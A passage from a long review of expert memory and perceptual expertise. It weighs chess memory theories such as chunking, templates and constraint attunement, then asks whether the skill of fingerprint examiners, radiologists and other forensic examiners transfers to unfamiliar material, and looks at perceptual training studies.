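| Experts (11) | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| Class A players (9) | 34.5% | 27.5% |

Exchanging left and right on the board lowered chess players' recall by 10.3 percentage points on average. In a simplified version of CHREST, in which every chunk recorded the exact squares of its pieces, recall fell by 11.4 points on boards with the same reflections. Gobet and Simon therefore concluded that chunks are tied to places on the board, and rejected Holding's lower estimate of how many chunks experts know.

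Experiments by Saariluoma support the same conclusion. He swapped two diagonally opposite quarters of a position, and players recalled the moved quarters even worse than random boards. Perhaps players ignored those quarters because they looked odd, with White's pieces where Black's should be. But Saariluoma also made boards by combining quarters from four different games, each in its original place, and players recalled these almost as well as real positions.

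The results do not refute all of Holding's argument. Players did not do reliably worse when only the two sides changed places, so the experiment does not show that people store separate chunks for White and Black. The program had separate chunks and lost only about two points on those boards, a drop that would be hard to detect in 25 people. Players also kept about four fifths of their recall after the left-right exchange. The program kept as much because many patterns occur on both sides of the board, but players may also remember some relations between pieces without remembering their squares. Gobet and Simon accept that both kinds of memory may operate together.

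### Three theories that do not rest on chunks

Ericsson and Kintsch's 1995 theory of long-term working memory starts from the fact that experts can store new information in long-term memory very quickly. With practice, they build a retrieval structure, a fixed set of cues to which they attach new items. People who memorise long lists often do this deliberately, by imagining each item at a different point along a familiar route. A chess player's retrieval structure would be a mental board of 64 squares.

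This theory directly explains why a second task hardly disturbs a master's memory, and it also covers many other skills, from memorising digits to taking restaurant orders. Its best evidence from chess is a study of one strong player who memorised a 40-move game without seeing a board. When asked about squares in random order, he named the piece on each within about 2 seconds and was right more than 95% of the time.

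The main difficulty for the theory is explaining recall of random boards. If each square has its own cue, a master should be able to store a piece on any square, whether or not the position makes sense. But masters who studied random boards for a full minute recalled only about 17 of 26 pieces. Gobet points out that the theory can avoid this problem if experts attach whole patterns to their cues. The theory would then explain recall mostly by pattern recognition, as chunking theory does.

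In Holding's theory, SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge), masters play better because they look further ahead, judge the resulting positions better and know more. They remember the gist of a position, such as a typical attack with one or two departures from the usual form, and do not need thousands of small patterns.

A good deal of evidence supports the emphasis on knowledge. When masters describe a position, they talk about openings and plans and almost never about clusters of pieces. Players also recall a board better if they hear a general description of it before seeing it rather than after. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* uses two boards to present Lane and Chang's work. A moderately competent player sees no common pattern in them, but an expert may recognise a shared strategic idea.

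In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) conceded Holding's criticisms that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small and that their theory made storage in long-term memory too slow. Both concessions led to templates. Gobet and Simon rejected his claim that chunking theory ignores looking ahead, because players can also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine.

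SEEK does worse where it makes definite claims. Holding thought that players store much of their knowledge in words, but repeating words aloud while looking at a position barely affects recall, whereas a task that uses visual and spatial memory reduces it sharply. Random positions have no gist to remember, so the theory does not explain why masters still recall them slightly better than weaker players do. SEEK also has no working program and does not specify how long learning takes, so researchers can seldom derive numerical predictions from it to test.

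Holistic processing means taking in an object or image as a whole instead of part by part. Researchers developed the idea mainly for faces, where people find it hard to judge one half while ignoring the other. Applied to expertise, the theory is that long practice with any class of similar objects leads people to see those objects as wholes too. This would explain why car experts lose their memory advantage when the cars are upside down, since all the parts are still there but not in their usual arrangement.

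The best evidence that chess masters take in several pieces at once is their speed. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, masters saw a board for a single second, too short a time to inspect 26 pieces one by one, and placed about 70% of the pieces correctly. Masters also look at the edges between squares more often than novices do, which is consistent with this explanation.

Players recalled boards that Saariluoma made from four games almost as well as real positions, even though these boards had no overall pattern. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of holistic processing, and it suggests that the wholes that matter for recall in chess may be regions of the board. A weaker version is hard to distinguish from template theory, because a template with a dozen pieces in its core is already close to a whole position.

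### The constraint attunement hypothesis

Vicente and Wang argued in 1998 that psychologists should work out what structure the material has before speculating about what happens in an expert's head. Under their constraint attunement hypothesis, experts can gain more when the material contains more structure relevant to their goals, provided they are attuned to that structure, meaning that they attend to it. Fully random material has no such structure, so experts should have no advantage on it.

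In chess, the structure runs from the number and kinds of pieces, through the rules of movement and tactics, up to strategy and the aim of winning. A master who sees that White is attacking on one side can rule out many arrangements of the pieces. The hypothesis applies to any field whose structure researchers can describe, but it does not describe how memory works. Vicente and Wang reported that it fitted all but one of the results they had reviewed.

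Vicente and Wang also offered an explanation for the small advantage on random boards. Researchers usually scramble a position from a master game, which leaves the same set of pieces on the board. If most such games still have both queens after 20 moves, a master who knows this can use it to help recall the scrambled position. Vicente and Wang therefore proposed a stricter test in which the pieces would also be chosen at random. Their hypothesis predicted no advantage for stronger players on such boards, while template theory predicted a small one.

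Gobet and Waters ran this test with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. On the fully random boards, a side might have three knights or no king. They calculated that only one such board in 34 would have the normal pair of kings. Each player saw five boards of each type, for 5 seconds per board. The table shows average recall for three of the five types.

| Players | Real positions | Usual random boards | Fully random boards |
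|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (7) | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts (12) | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Class A and B (10) | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Class C and D (7) | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

Stronger players recalled slightly more of the fully random boards (r = .34). After allowing for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimated that a grandmaster would recall about 1.25 more pieces than an average club player. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly half a piece to two pieces. CHREST had predicted a difference of about 1.5 pieces. The stronger players did not report trying harder, and they did not handle the mouse better or place noticeably more pieces on wrong squares.

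This counts against the prediction of no advantage, but the results fit the hypothesis's broader idea. Skill mattered most on real positions and less as the boards became more random, as Vicente and Wang expected. They could also reply that a random board contains a little structure by chance. Template theory explains the master's small lead the same way, since chunks can match only patterns that are on the board. Gobet and Waters answer that their procedure was not biased towards patterns that only masters know. Even so, the hypothesis would fit their results if it counted accidental structure. It would then need a way to measure that structure, because otherwise it could explain any small advantage after the fact.

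### What a successful simulation establishes

CHREST produces scores much like those of chess players with only a network of tests, three places in short-term memory and a few fixed learning times. A program must specify all of these details to run, whereas a verbal theory can leave them open. Gobet and Waters used the same version of CHREST as an earlier study and did not adjust its settings to fit their results. But they used the real positions to choose the network for each group of players, so only the random boards tested the program's predictions.

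Across the four groups and five types of board, CHREST's scores accounted for 89% of the variation in the players' averages, but most of that variation comes from the large difference between real and random boards, which several theories predict. The program's typical error was 6.7 percentage points, larger than the gap between the best and worst groups on fully random boards. The predicted gain from playing strength, 1.5 pieces against 1.25, is a better test of the theory than the overall fit.

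CHREST's clearest failure was on boards where Gobet and Waters had randomised only a third of the pieces. The network representing grandmasters recalled 53% of the pieces, while the grandmasters themselves recalled 28%. Some players said they had concentrated on a small part of any odd-looking board. When Gobet and Waters restricted the program to two rows, the effect of skill came closer to the effect in humans. But they made this change after seeing the results and had not recorded which players used the strategy.

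A good fit cannot show that people use the same steps as the program, because a different mechanism might produce the same scores. For example, Gobet and Waters mention that masters may identify individual pieces faster, which would help on any board. A program is more convincing when it also reproduces other kinds of data, as CHREST has done in considerable detail with players' eye movements.

### Material for which nobody has stored patterns

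These theories explain expert memory differently, but they make very similar predictions about what happens when an expert in one field meets a completely unfamiliar class of material. The table shows what each theory implies about how that expert would compare with a novice who is equally new to the material.

| Theory | Source of the expert's advantage | Completely new material |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking theory | Stored groups that match what is there | No advantage; both people need about 8 seconds to learn each new chunk |
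| Template theory | The same, plus templates with quick slots | No advantage; each person can hold about three single elements |
| Long-term working memory | Practised cues for one kind of material | No advantage until someone builds new cues |
| SEEK | Knowledge of typical themes and plans | No memory advantage, because the old themes do not apply |
| Holistic processing | Practice in seeing one class of objects as wholes | No advantage, unless the new objects share the familiar arrangement of parts |
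| Constraint attunement | Attention to structure that matters for the goal | No advantage, however much structure there is, until someone learns to attend to it |

An experiment that finds no advantage on new material therefore cannot show which theory is right. A large advantage would be a problem for all the theories, and researchers would have to look for another cause, such as general ability or a better strategy. General factors do affect recall. On Gobet and Waters' fully random boards, players of equal strength recalled about 2.6 percentage points less for each extra decade of age.

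But few materials are completely new. People who have never seen Kannada numerals still know loops, curves and strokes from other scripts. In a chunking network, those familiar features could lead to a stored shape that resembles the new one but differs in some detail. CHREST makes this kind of error in chess when it retrieves a chunk that includes pieces not on the board. On this account, experience with a similar script could help people remember an unfamiliar numeral but also cause them to get some of its details wrong.

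Templates may also explain why readers know how much a handwritten 2 can vary but not how much *mūru* can. A template includes what stays the same across a family of chess positions and what varies, and long experience with a digit may produce similar knowledge. This extends the theory, since the simulations described here tested memory for chess positions, not judgements about handwriting.

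## Tests of working experts on material outside their field

The main theories of expert memory all predict that experts have no advantage on completely new material. Researchers have tested this on people who compare or read images for a living, using material from outside their fields. Fingerprint examiners and radiologists have often failed to do significantly better than novices. But in the largest of these studies, forensic examiners beat novices on every comparison task, including one that nobody had practised.

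### Fingerprint examiners and upside-down faces

Ford and Keane base their claim that experts' advantage disappears outside their field on Searston and Tangen's study, which tested fingerprint examiners on upside-down faces. Photographs of the same face vary, as do impressions of the same finger, so both tasks require the viewer to distinguish that variation from a real difference in identity. But knowledge of fingerprint ridges should not help with faces.

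One of the two experiments was a search task in which participants had to click on the odd one out of 40 images on a screen. For fingerprints, the odd one was a loop among 39 whorls or a whorl among 39 loops (two common ridge patterns). For faces, it was an upside-down man among 39 upside-down women, or the reverse, with the hair hidden. Someone clicking at random would be right 2.5% of the time.

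| Search task | 16 examiners | 16 students |
|---|---|---|
| Prints: correct | 92% | 32% |
| Prints: average time | 11.4 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| Upside-down faces: correct | 74% | 61% |
| Upside-down faces: average time | 21.7 seconds | 11.1 seconds |

The examiners led by 60 percentage points on prints and by 13 on faces. That 47-point drop has a rough 95% confidence interval of 33 to 62 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the examiners' advantage in this task therefore depended on the material. But some of it may have been plain knowledge. Examiners use the terms "loop" and "whorl" at work, while the students had just learned them from a video, and everyone can already tell men from women.

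It is much less clear that the examiners had no advantage on faces. The confidence interval for their 13-point lead, about −1 to 26 points, only just includes zero, and Searston and Tangen write that this higher accuracy deserves further investigation.

The examiners could also have done better on faces because they were more patient. They spent almost twice as long as the students on each screen of faces. Students who took longer tended to be more accurate (r = .49, p = .054). Examiners who took longer did not (r = −.17), but with 16 people per group, both correlations are very imprecise.

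In the other experiment, a new group of 16 examiners and 16 students saw two images side by side for 400 milliseconds, long enough for about two eye movements but too short for patience to help. They then judged whether the prints came from the same finger, or whether the upside-down faces belonged to the same person. On prints, the examiners' average A′ was .78 and the students' was .72 (guessing gives .5), a difference of 0.87 standard deviations (p = .023). On faces, the averages were .59 and .57, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (p = .67).

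Searston and Tangen take this as further evidence that the skill did not carry over to faces. But a significant difference on prints and a non-significant one on faces do not show that the examiners' lead was larger on prints, and a direct test of that was not significant (p = .26). The faces were also so hard at this speed that everyone scored close to guessing, which limited how large a lead the examiners could have.

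Averaged over the two experiments, the examiners' advantage on upside-down faces is about 0.43 standard deviations, with a rough 95% interval from just below zero to 0.9. That average is close to Brysbaert's smallest difference of interest. The study therefore shows that the examiners' advantage shrinks outside their field, at least in the search task, but it has too little data to show that the advantage disappears.

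The study also contains some evidence of a general skill. In the matching experiment, people who did well on prints tended to do well on faces, with similar correlations among examiners (r = .52) and students (r = .51). Searston and Tangen accept that examiners may draw on general perceptual ability as well as their memory for prints.

### New tasks with whole and scrambled prints

Fingerprint examiners keep some of their advantage when the material is familiar but the question is new. They normally judge whether two prints came from the same finger. Searston and Tangen (2017), in *The style of a stranger*, asked 23 examiners and 23 students whether prints from different fingers came from the same person. Each participant saw 60 sets of five prints and had to say whether the fifth print came from the same person as the other four.

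In an unfamiliar task, the examiners were right nearly 76% of the time and the students nearly 69%, according to the Psychonomic Society's *When 5 fingers make a person*. The examiners were still more accurate when they had fewer prints to go on. When asked how they had approached the task, the examiners typically said they did not know and expected to have done badly. They were also less confident than the students, despite being more accurate, at 2.4 against 3.1 on a six-point scale.

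The examiners' 7-point lead is much smaller than the 23-point lead Thompson and Tangen found when examiners and students compared two prints on screen. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in other ways, but it suggests that experts can lose much of their advantage when asked a new question, even about familiar material.

Scrambled prints gave a more complicated result. In *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, Robson, Tangen and Searston compared 44 examiners with 44 novices, each matched to an examiner of the same sex and of similar age and education. Novices who did at least as well as their match earned a bonus. This design makes the comparison much fairer than one with undergraduates.

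The participants did two tasks. In one, they looked for a small fragment of ridge detail in a larger print. In the other, they looked for a single difference between two otherwise identical prints. Half the prints were intact. In the rest, the researchers had used photo-editing software to replace the ridges around the target with other ridge-like detail. Some targets, such as a point where a ridge ends, were useful for identifying a print, and others, such as a smudge, were less useful.

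The table shows a score that combines speed and accuracy. Across all participants and conditions, the average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

| Task and target | Intact: examiners | Intact: novices | Scrambled: examiners | Scrambled: novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a useful fragment | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Find a less useful fragment | −0.54 | −0.75 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Spot a change to a useful feature | 1.28 | 0.49 | −0.32 | −0.59 |
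| Spot a change to a less useful feature | 1.02 | 0.11 | −0.98 | −1.02 |

Averaged over both kinds of target, the examiners did better than the novices on intact prints and about as well on scrambled ones. In the fragment task, however, the examiners were clearly better than the novices at finding useful fragments on scrambled prints (p = .002) but worse at finding less useful ones (p = .023), and these differences nearly cancel out in the average.

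Robson and colleagues had predicted that examiners would outperform non-experts only when the target was useful and the print intact. Neither task showed this pattern, and the researchers made the detailed comparisons only afterwards, to find out why. They suggest that examiners are better at holding a useful fragment in mind. Examiners may also know where to look, because each target stayed in its usual place. A delta, for example, which is a Y-shaped meeting of ridges, tends to lie near a bottom corner of a print.

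On either explanation, the examiners were using what they knew about prints. The fragment was still a piece of a real print, much as a scrambled chess board can still contain a familiar pair of pieces. The result therefore shows that experts can keep some of their advantage when their material is scrambled, but not that examiners' skill transfers to new material.

### Radiologists away from medical images

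Radiologists' skill does not seem to help them search ordinary pictures. Nodine and Krupinski (1998), in *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, had radiologists and lay people search busy scenes for the cartoon character Waldo or the hidden word NINA. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The radiologists took longer on average to search the pictures and to first look at a target.

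Kelly, Rainford and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images*, tested 20 doctors, from interns in their first week to consultant radiologists. The doctors looked for hospital symbols on three maps, which contained six in total, and then for the odd one out in three sets of shapes. Consultants found an average of 5.6 hospitals and interns 5.8, and everyone found all the odd shapes.

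The 20 doctors together missed only 4 of 120 hospitals, so the test was too easy for even a radiologist who was excellent at reading maps to score much higher than an intern. Eye tracking could still reveal differences in speed. Consultants took an average of 6.7 seconds to first look at a hospital and interns took 8.5, but the four groups did not differ significantly. With only four to six doctors per group, the study could have detected only very large differences.

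One strength of the study was that the same doctors had just searched chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. On that task the groups differed significantly, despite their small size. Radiologists took about 0.6 seconds to look at the collapsed lung, and interns took more than 2. The radiologists' large advantage on X-rays evidently did not carry over in full to maps.

*The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* lists several other tests in which radiologists showed no reliable advantage. In one, radiologists and lay people did a picture-comparison task designed to resemble medical imaging. In another, radiologists and medical students watched for repeats in a series of faces, rooms and tools. In *Eyes-On Training and Radiological Expertise*, Beck, Martin and colleagues (2012) asked veterinary students and working vets to spot changes in animal X-rays and in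 everyday scenes. The vets and the students who had practised reading X-rays did better on the X-rays than on the scenes, and the vets' scores were unrelated to how much experience they had.

Several non-significant results can hide a real effect, as happened with random chess boards, where nearly all the small differences favoured the strongest players. The radiology results do not favour the experts as consistently. Nodine and Krupinski's radiologists were slower than lay people, and Kelly and colleagues' consultants found slightly fewer hospitals on a map than the interns did. If radiologists have any advantage in searching maps and pictures, it is probably small.

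Radiologists seem to be better than novices at detecting faint signals. *An expert advantage in detecting unfamiliar visual signals in noise* (2020) describes an experiment in which 10 radiologists and two groups of novices had to say whether a visually noisy image contained a texture that none of them had seen before. The radiologists could detect fainter textures than the novices in every condition and on both days of testing. This was not because they were more inclined to say that a texture was present. All the groups improved equally from one day to the next. The results fit earlier evidence that radiologists are better at finding faint dots.

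People who read medical images may also judge sizes better when the surroundings are misleading. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) tested 107 students and 44 medical image readers on four illusions. The readers were radiologists, trainee radiologists, and radiographers who write reports on scans.

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger when small circles surround it and smaller when large ones do. Participants had to pick the larger of two circles while the surrounding circles made the other one look larger. Image readers were right 49% of the time and students 29%. Guessing would give 50%, so the illusion often led the students to the wrong answer.

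The readers also did better on the Ponzo illusion (61% against 52%), in which converging lines make one of two bars look longer. On the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads change the apparent length of a line, the readers did better only when the lines differed considerably in length (96% against 87%). The two groups did not differ significantly on the Shepard tabletops, two identical shapes that look different because they point in different directions.

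Wincza and colleagues suggest that image readers learn to ignore irrelevant surroundings. Readers often judge the size of a tumour or blood vessel by eye and then measure it on screen, which gives them immediate feedback. This explanation fits the lack of a difference on the tabletops, which have no misleading surroundings. But Wincza and colleagues had predicted that readers would be less susceptible to the illusions in general, so they were partly explaining the exception after the fact. They add that the tabletops may have been too hard for everyone.

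Neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed per day made a significant difference to how well the image readers did, though more experienced readers might be expected to do better if practice reduces the illusions. The researchers excluded 46 people who did badly on check questions, including about a quarter of the image readers and a similar share of the students. Because the shares were similar, the exclusions probably do not explain the difference between the two groups, but they make the sample less typical.

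### Forensic examiners who beat novices outside their field

The best evidence for transfer comes from Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of all trades, master of one*. They recruited 13 face examiners, 42 fingerprint examiners and 30 firearms examiners, who compare the marks that guns leave on spent cartridge cases. They also recruited 93 novices online. All the participants judged whether pairs of images had the same source, in separate tasks for faces, fingerprints, cartridge cases and novel objects (artificial prints supposedly made by stamping tools). Each task had 40 pairs, half of them matching.

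The researchers report sensitivity (d′), which can be converted into hit and false-alarm rates by assuming that people do not favour either answer. The hit rate is then the share of the standard bell curve below d′/2, and the false-alarm rate is the remainder. For a d′ of 2.29, d′/2 is about 1.15, which gives 87% hits and 13% false alarms. The table applies this conversion to group averages, so its percentages are illustrative.

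| Material | Novices | Examiners from other fields | Examiners in their own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.65 (80% hits, 20% false alarms) | 1.91 (83%, 17%) | 2.19 (86%, 14%) |
| Fingerprints | 0.38 (58%, 42%) | 1.60 (79%, 21%) | 2.91 (93%, 7%) |
| Cartridge cases | 2.31 (88%, 12%) | 3.16 (94%, 6%) | 3.39 (95%, 5%) |
| Novel objects | 1.41 (76%, 24%) | 2.29 (87%, 13%) | nobody's field |

Examiners did best in their own field, but they also beat novices on the other material tested. On fingerprints and faces, examiners from other fields beat novices by about half as much as the specialists did. On cartridge cases, they beat novices by about four fifths as much, though scores were so high that the specialists had little room to do better. On 100 pairs of novel objects, novices would make about 24 errors and examiners about 13.

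None of the examiners worked with the novel objects, yet on average they scored well above the novices. This contradicts Ford and Keane's claim that experts and novices do equally well in a domain that is new to everyone.

Growns and colleagues advise caution because they recruited fewer than the 50 examiners they had planned for each of the three fields. They therefore combined examiners across fields and treated the analysis as exploratory. An exploratory analysis gives researchers more freedom to choose comparisons, so some of its significant results are likely to be flukes.

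The specialists' leads over other examiners on faces (p = .032) and cartridge cases (p = .047) are the weakest results, and would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The evidence that examiners beat novices outside their field is much stronger. If the groups were really equal, the chance of so large a difference on fingerprints, cartridge cases or novel objects would be well below one in a thousand. The result on faces is less secure (p = .007). Choosing different comparisons might change the size of the examiners' advantage, but would be unlikely to remove it.

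Combining examiners also hid a large difference between fields. On fingerprints, the face examiners averaged a d′ of 2.20 and the firearms examiners 1.34. Participants named only their primary field, so some of the face examiners may have worked with prints before. Experience with prints could not explain the results on novel objects, where all three groups of examiners scored between 2.20 and 2.47.

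### Talent, effort or practice

Examiners could beat novices at unfamiliar comparisons without having learned anything that transfers, if forensic work attracts or retains people who were already good at such comparisons. *Match me if you can*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives this idea some support. It found that a general ability partly accounts for how well untrained people compare faces, fingerprints, cartridge cases and artificial prints. Examiners selected for this ability would do better than average on all four from their first day.

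Some forensic organisations use tests to select people for face comparison. Radiology departments mostly select trainees without such tests, according to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, relying on academic record, letters of recommendation and a short interview. People who are good at visual tasks may still be more likely to apply, or to stay.

Wincza and colleagues tried to rule out self-selection by comparing 12 radiography students with 12 psychology students. They found no significant difference in susceptibility to illusions (p = .32) and concluded that the image readers' advantage probably comes from training. But the reported statistics imply that the two student groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations in one direction or the other. With so few people, the true difference could easily be twice as large, so the comparison does not rule out self-selection.

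A difference in effort could also explain the examiners' advantage. In Growns and colleagues' study, the novices received £6.50 for about an hour's work and the examiners received nothing, though the best performers in each task could win £500 vouchers. Novices scored higher than examiners on a motivation questionnaire (5.15 against 4.80 out of 7), and the researchers conclude that motivation does not explain the advantage.

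This evidence is weaker than it looks. The score combined questions about effort, enjoyment and how competent people felt, so an examiner could have tried hard and still scored low. Examiners who volunteer for an unpaid hour of tests may also be keener or more capable than their colleagues.

Another task in the same study is better evidence that the examiners weren't simply trying harder at everything. Participants had to learn how often certain features appeared in a series of patterns, with the same prizes on offer. Examiners did not do significantly better than novices (p = .15). If they had been trying harder at everything, they should have done clearly better here too.

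The researchers also tested whether the examiners who did best in their own field did best outside it, and found no clear correlation (r = −.09, with a rough 95% interval from −.30 to .13). This is some evidence against both explanations. If examiners had a general talent for comparison, or had built up a general skill through their work, those who did best in one task should tend to do best in the others.

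Growns and colleagues suggest that training makes examiners perform so similarly in their own field that their scores there no longer predict much. Searston and Tangen did find a clear correlation between examiners' scores on prints and on upside-down faces in their matching experiment, but with only 16 examiners, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to about .8.

Searston and Tangen also cite a study in which turning faces upside down harmed the performance of professional face examiners less than that of undergraduates. The researchers found no such difference when they compared the examiners with other professionals.

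### Why some studies find transfer and others do not

Much of the disagreement over faces comes from sample size. The table gives the results of the two main forensic studies in standard deviations. The intervals are rough calculations from the published figures.

| Task outside the experts' field | Experts and novices | Experts' lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search upside-down faces (Searston and Tangen) | 16 and 16 | 0.70 | 0.0 to 1.4 |
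| Match upside-down faces in 400 ms (Searston and Tangen) | 16 and 16 | 0.16 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| Match upright faces (Growns and colleagues) | 72 and 93 | 0.42 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Match cartridge cases (Growns and colleagues) | 55 and 93 | 1.05 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Match novel objects (Growns and colleagues) | 85 and 93 | 1.34 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Match fingerprints (Growns and colleagues) | 43 and 93 | 1.78 | 1.4 to 2.2 |

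On faces, the study that people cite against transfer does not contradict the study that found it. The experts' average lead was 0.43 standard deviations in the first and 0.42 in the second, though it was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the larger study. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks differed and upside-down faces are much less familiar than upright ones.

Examiners' lead over novices was much larger on cartridge cases, prints and novel objects than on faces, and sample size cannot explain the difference. A likely reason is that the first three all show marks that an object has left on a surface, so someone used to one kind may already know which details to compare and which differences to ignore in the others. Novices also have less to learn about faces, because everybody has a lifetime of practice with them.

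The radiology results fit this explanation fairly well. Finding Waldo and reading an X-ray both involve searching, but the pictures look nothing alike, and radiologists showed no advantage at finding Waldo. They did better than novices with faint textures in noise, which are much closer to what they deal with every day, though this group included only 10 radiologists.

However, skill does not always transfer even when the material and task are similar. Growns and colleagues cite a study in which experts on modern cars were better than novices at telling modern cars apart, but not antique ones. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* quotes researchers who say that even within radiology, skill with chest X-rays does not directly transfer to mammograms. No one has a measure of similarity that would predict these results, so it is easy to call two materials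 similar just because skill transferred between them.

Examiners' advantage on unfamiliar material may also depend on how long they can look. They may carry a method from one material to another, such as choosing a distinctive detail in one image and checking for it in the other. This takes more than 400 milliseconds, which may be why Searston and Tangen's examiners had a smaller lead on faces in the matching task than in the search task, where they took their time. Growns and colleagues measured accuracy but not speed, so their examiners may have done better partly by looking for longer. Researchers could test this by giving examiners and novices the same novel objects under several time limits.

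None of these studies tested the examiners or radiologists before they trained, so the examiners' lead on novel objects could come from a general skill at comparing things that they learned or from one they already had.

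## Training studies: how novices acquire the skill and how far it spreads

Comparing forensic examiners with novices cannot show whether the examiners' lead on unfamiliar objects comes from practice or from talent. Training studies start with novices, so career choice cannot explain the result. If researchers also randomly assign the novices to different kinds of training, the groups should differ in talent only by chance, and a large difference at the end probably comes from the training. Many studies train just one group and compare its scores before and after, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the test.

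### Learning birds by species or by family

Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005), in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, spent six days training students on photographs of 10 species of owl and 10 species of wading bird, such as herons and egrets. One group learned the owls by species but called every wading bird "wading bird". The other group did the reverse. Everyone had the same number of trials with each family, so the main difference was how specific the labels were.

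Before and after training, the students saw two birds in quick succession, each for 150 milliseconds, and judged whether they were the same species. The table shows their average sensitivity (d′).

| Pictures tested | Family learned by species | Family learned only as "owl" or "wading bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, before training | 1.87 | 1.66 |
| Training pictures, after training | 4.13 | 2.21 |
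| New pictures of the same species | 2.59 | 1.85 |
| New species of the same family | 2.07 | 1.77 |

Seeing the birds repeatedly without species labels helped a little, but learning the species helped far more. The students took longer over species judgements, so they may also have looked at those birds for longer. Much of what they learned was specific to the training photographs, since they did much worse with new pictures of the same species. Species training still gave them a clear advantage on the new pictures.

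The evidence for transfer to new species is weaker. Tanaka and colleagues found a significant advantage for wading birds (2.24 against 1.87) but not for owls (1.90 against 1.67). They also compared only the scores after training, although the students already scored 0.21 higher before training on the family they were about to learn by species. Their lead on new species after training was only 0.30.

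Removing students from the study may have caused the early lead. Tanaka and colleagues removed 7 of the 28 students after the first day for failing to learn six species. A student who struggled to tell owls apart would have been removed if they were in the group learning owl species, but not if they were in the group that only had to call them owls. The 0.74 lead on new pictures is too large for this to explain easily.

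Unlike experienced birdwatchers, the students still took longer to confirm a bird's species (0.75 seconds) than its family (0.66 seconds) on the last day of training.

### Invented objects and earlier experience

Most people have seen an owl before, so some researchers train them on invented objects instead. The best known are Greebles, computer-generated figures with a few protruding parts. People are sensitive to how the parts of a face are arranged, and Gauthier and Tarr (1997), in *Becoming a "Greeble" Expert*, found that about ten hours of training made them more sensitive to the arrangement of a Greeble's parts. In a 1998 study that Tanaka and colleagues describe, trained people also learned the names of new Greebles in fewer trials than novices did.

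How specific the labels are matters for invented objects too. In *Beyond Shape*, Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009) trained two groups on objects called Ziggerins. One group learned to tell individual Ziggerins apart, and the other learned to sort them into broad classes. Individual training increased activity in part of the right fusiform gyrus, an area on the underside of the brain that is also active when experts look at objects from their domain. Sorting into classes changed the visual cortex in a different way. The kind of practice must have made the difference, because both groups had seen the same objects.

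People usually recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, and researchers typically attribute this to more practice at telling own-race faces apart. Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026), in *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*, produced a similar gap with training that controlled what people learned about artificial races.

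Earlier experience also affects how people see new members of a category. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* describes a 2020 study in which a few days of repeated exposure made members of a category look more distinct. When people already had some experience of the category, the change was greatest for fine distinctions. Participants apparently could not learn facts about the items, so the exposure seems to have changed how they saw them. Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, report a related effect in medicine, where learning to classify skin lesions changed how alike the lesions looked.

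This suggests that experts and novices learn different things from the same new examples. Someone who knows a class well can get better at telling near-identical members apart, while a beginner may still be learning which differences matter.

### Sensing an abnormality at a glance

Radiologists can often tell that a scan is abnormal before they have found anything wrong with it. Researchers call this first impression the gist. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) reports that radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second distinguish normal from abnormal with a d′ of about 1.1. They even do better than chance, with a d′ of 0.59, when they see only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other.

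There are two main explanations. Kundel and Nodine proposed in 1975 that radiologists compare a scan with a mental template of a normal one and look where the two differ. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists pick up the overall texture of the image, from which they can sense that something is wrong but not where.

In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023) tested whether novices could acquire this ability quickly. They trained 20 undergraduates to sort microscope images of skin into normal tissue and four kinds of disease. A computer program gave feedback after each answer, highlighted the diseased area, and dropped a category once the student had identified it quickly and correctly three times in a row. Training took 45 minutes on average and about 315 images.

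The students then saw images for half a second each and judged whether each one was normal. Their d′ was 1.06, equivalent to about 70% hits and 30% false alarms for someone who does not favour either answer. They did about as well on new images (1.03) as on familiar ones (1.10), so they were not just remembering pictures. Even when they said they were guessing, their d′ was 0.68.

The students were much worse at naming the disease. When they correctly called an image abnormal, they picked the right disease out of four 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the half-second test, they had classified only 42% of new images correctly when choosing from all five categories. Three correct answers in a row can be partly luck, so some students probably finished training without mastering the categories.

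Students who needed fewer normal images to finish training were better at detecting abnormalities when they said they knew the answer. DiGirolamo and colleagues take this as support for the template theory and suggest first teaching doctors what normal tissue looks like. But they tested six predictors on only 20 people, which makes a chance finding more likely. The study also had no half-second test before training and no untrained group, so it does not show how much of the ability came from the 45 minutes of training.

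Raat and colleagues did test people before training, and found much smaller gains. Fifteen novices completed nine sessions with nearly 6,500 mammograms in total. After each answer, they learned only whether the mammogram was normal or abnormal. Their average d′ for mammograms shown for half a second rose from 0.27 to 0.38, but the effect of training was not statistically significant (p = .077).

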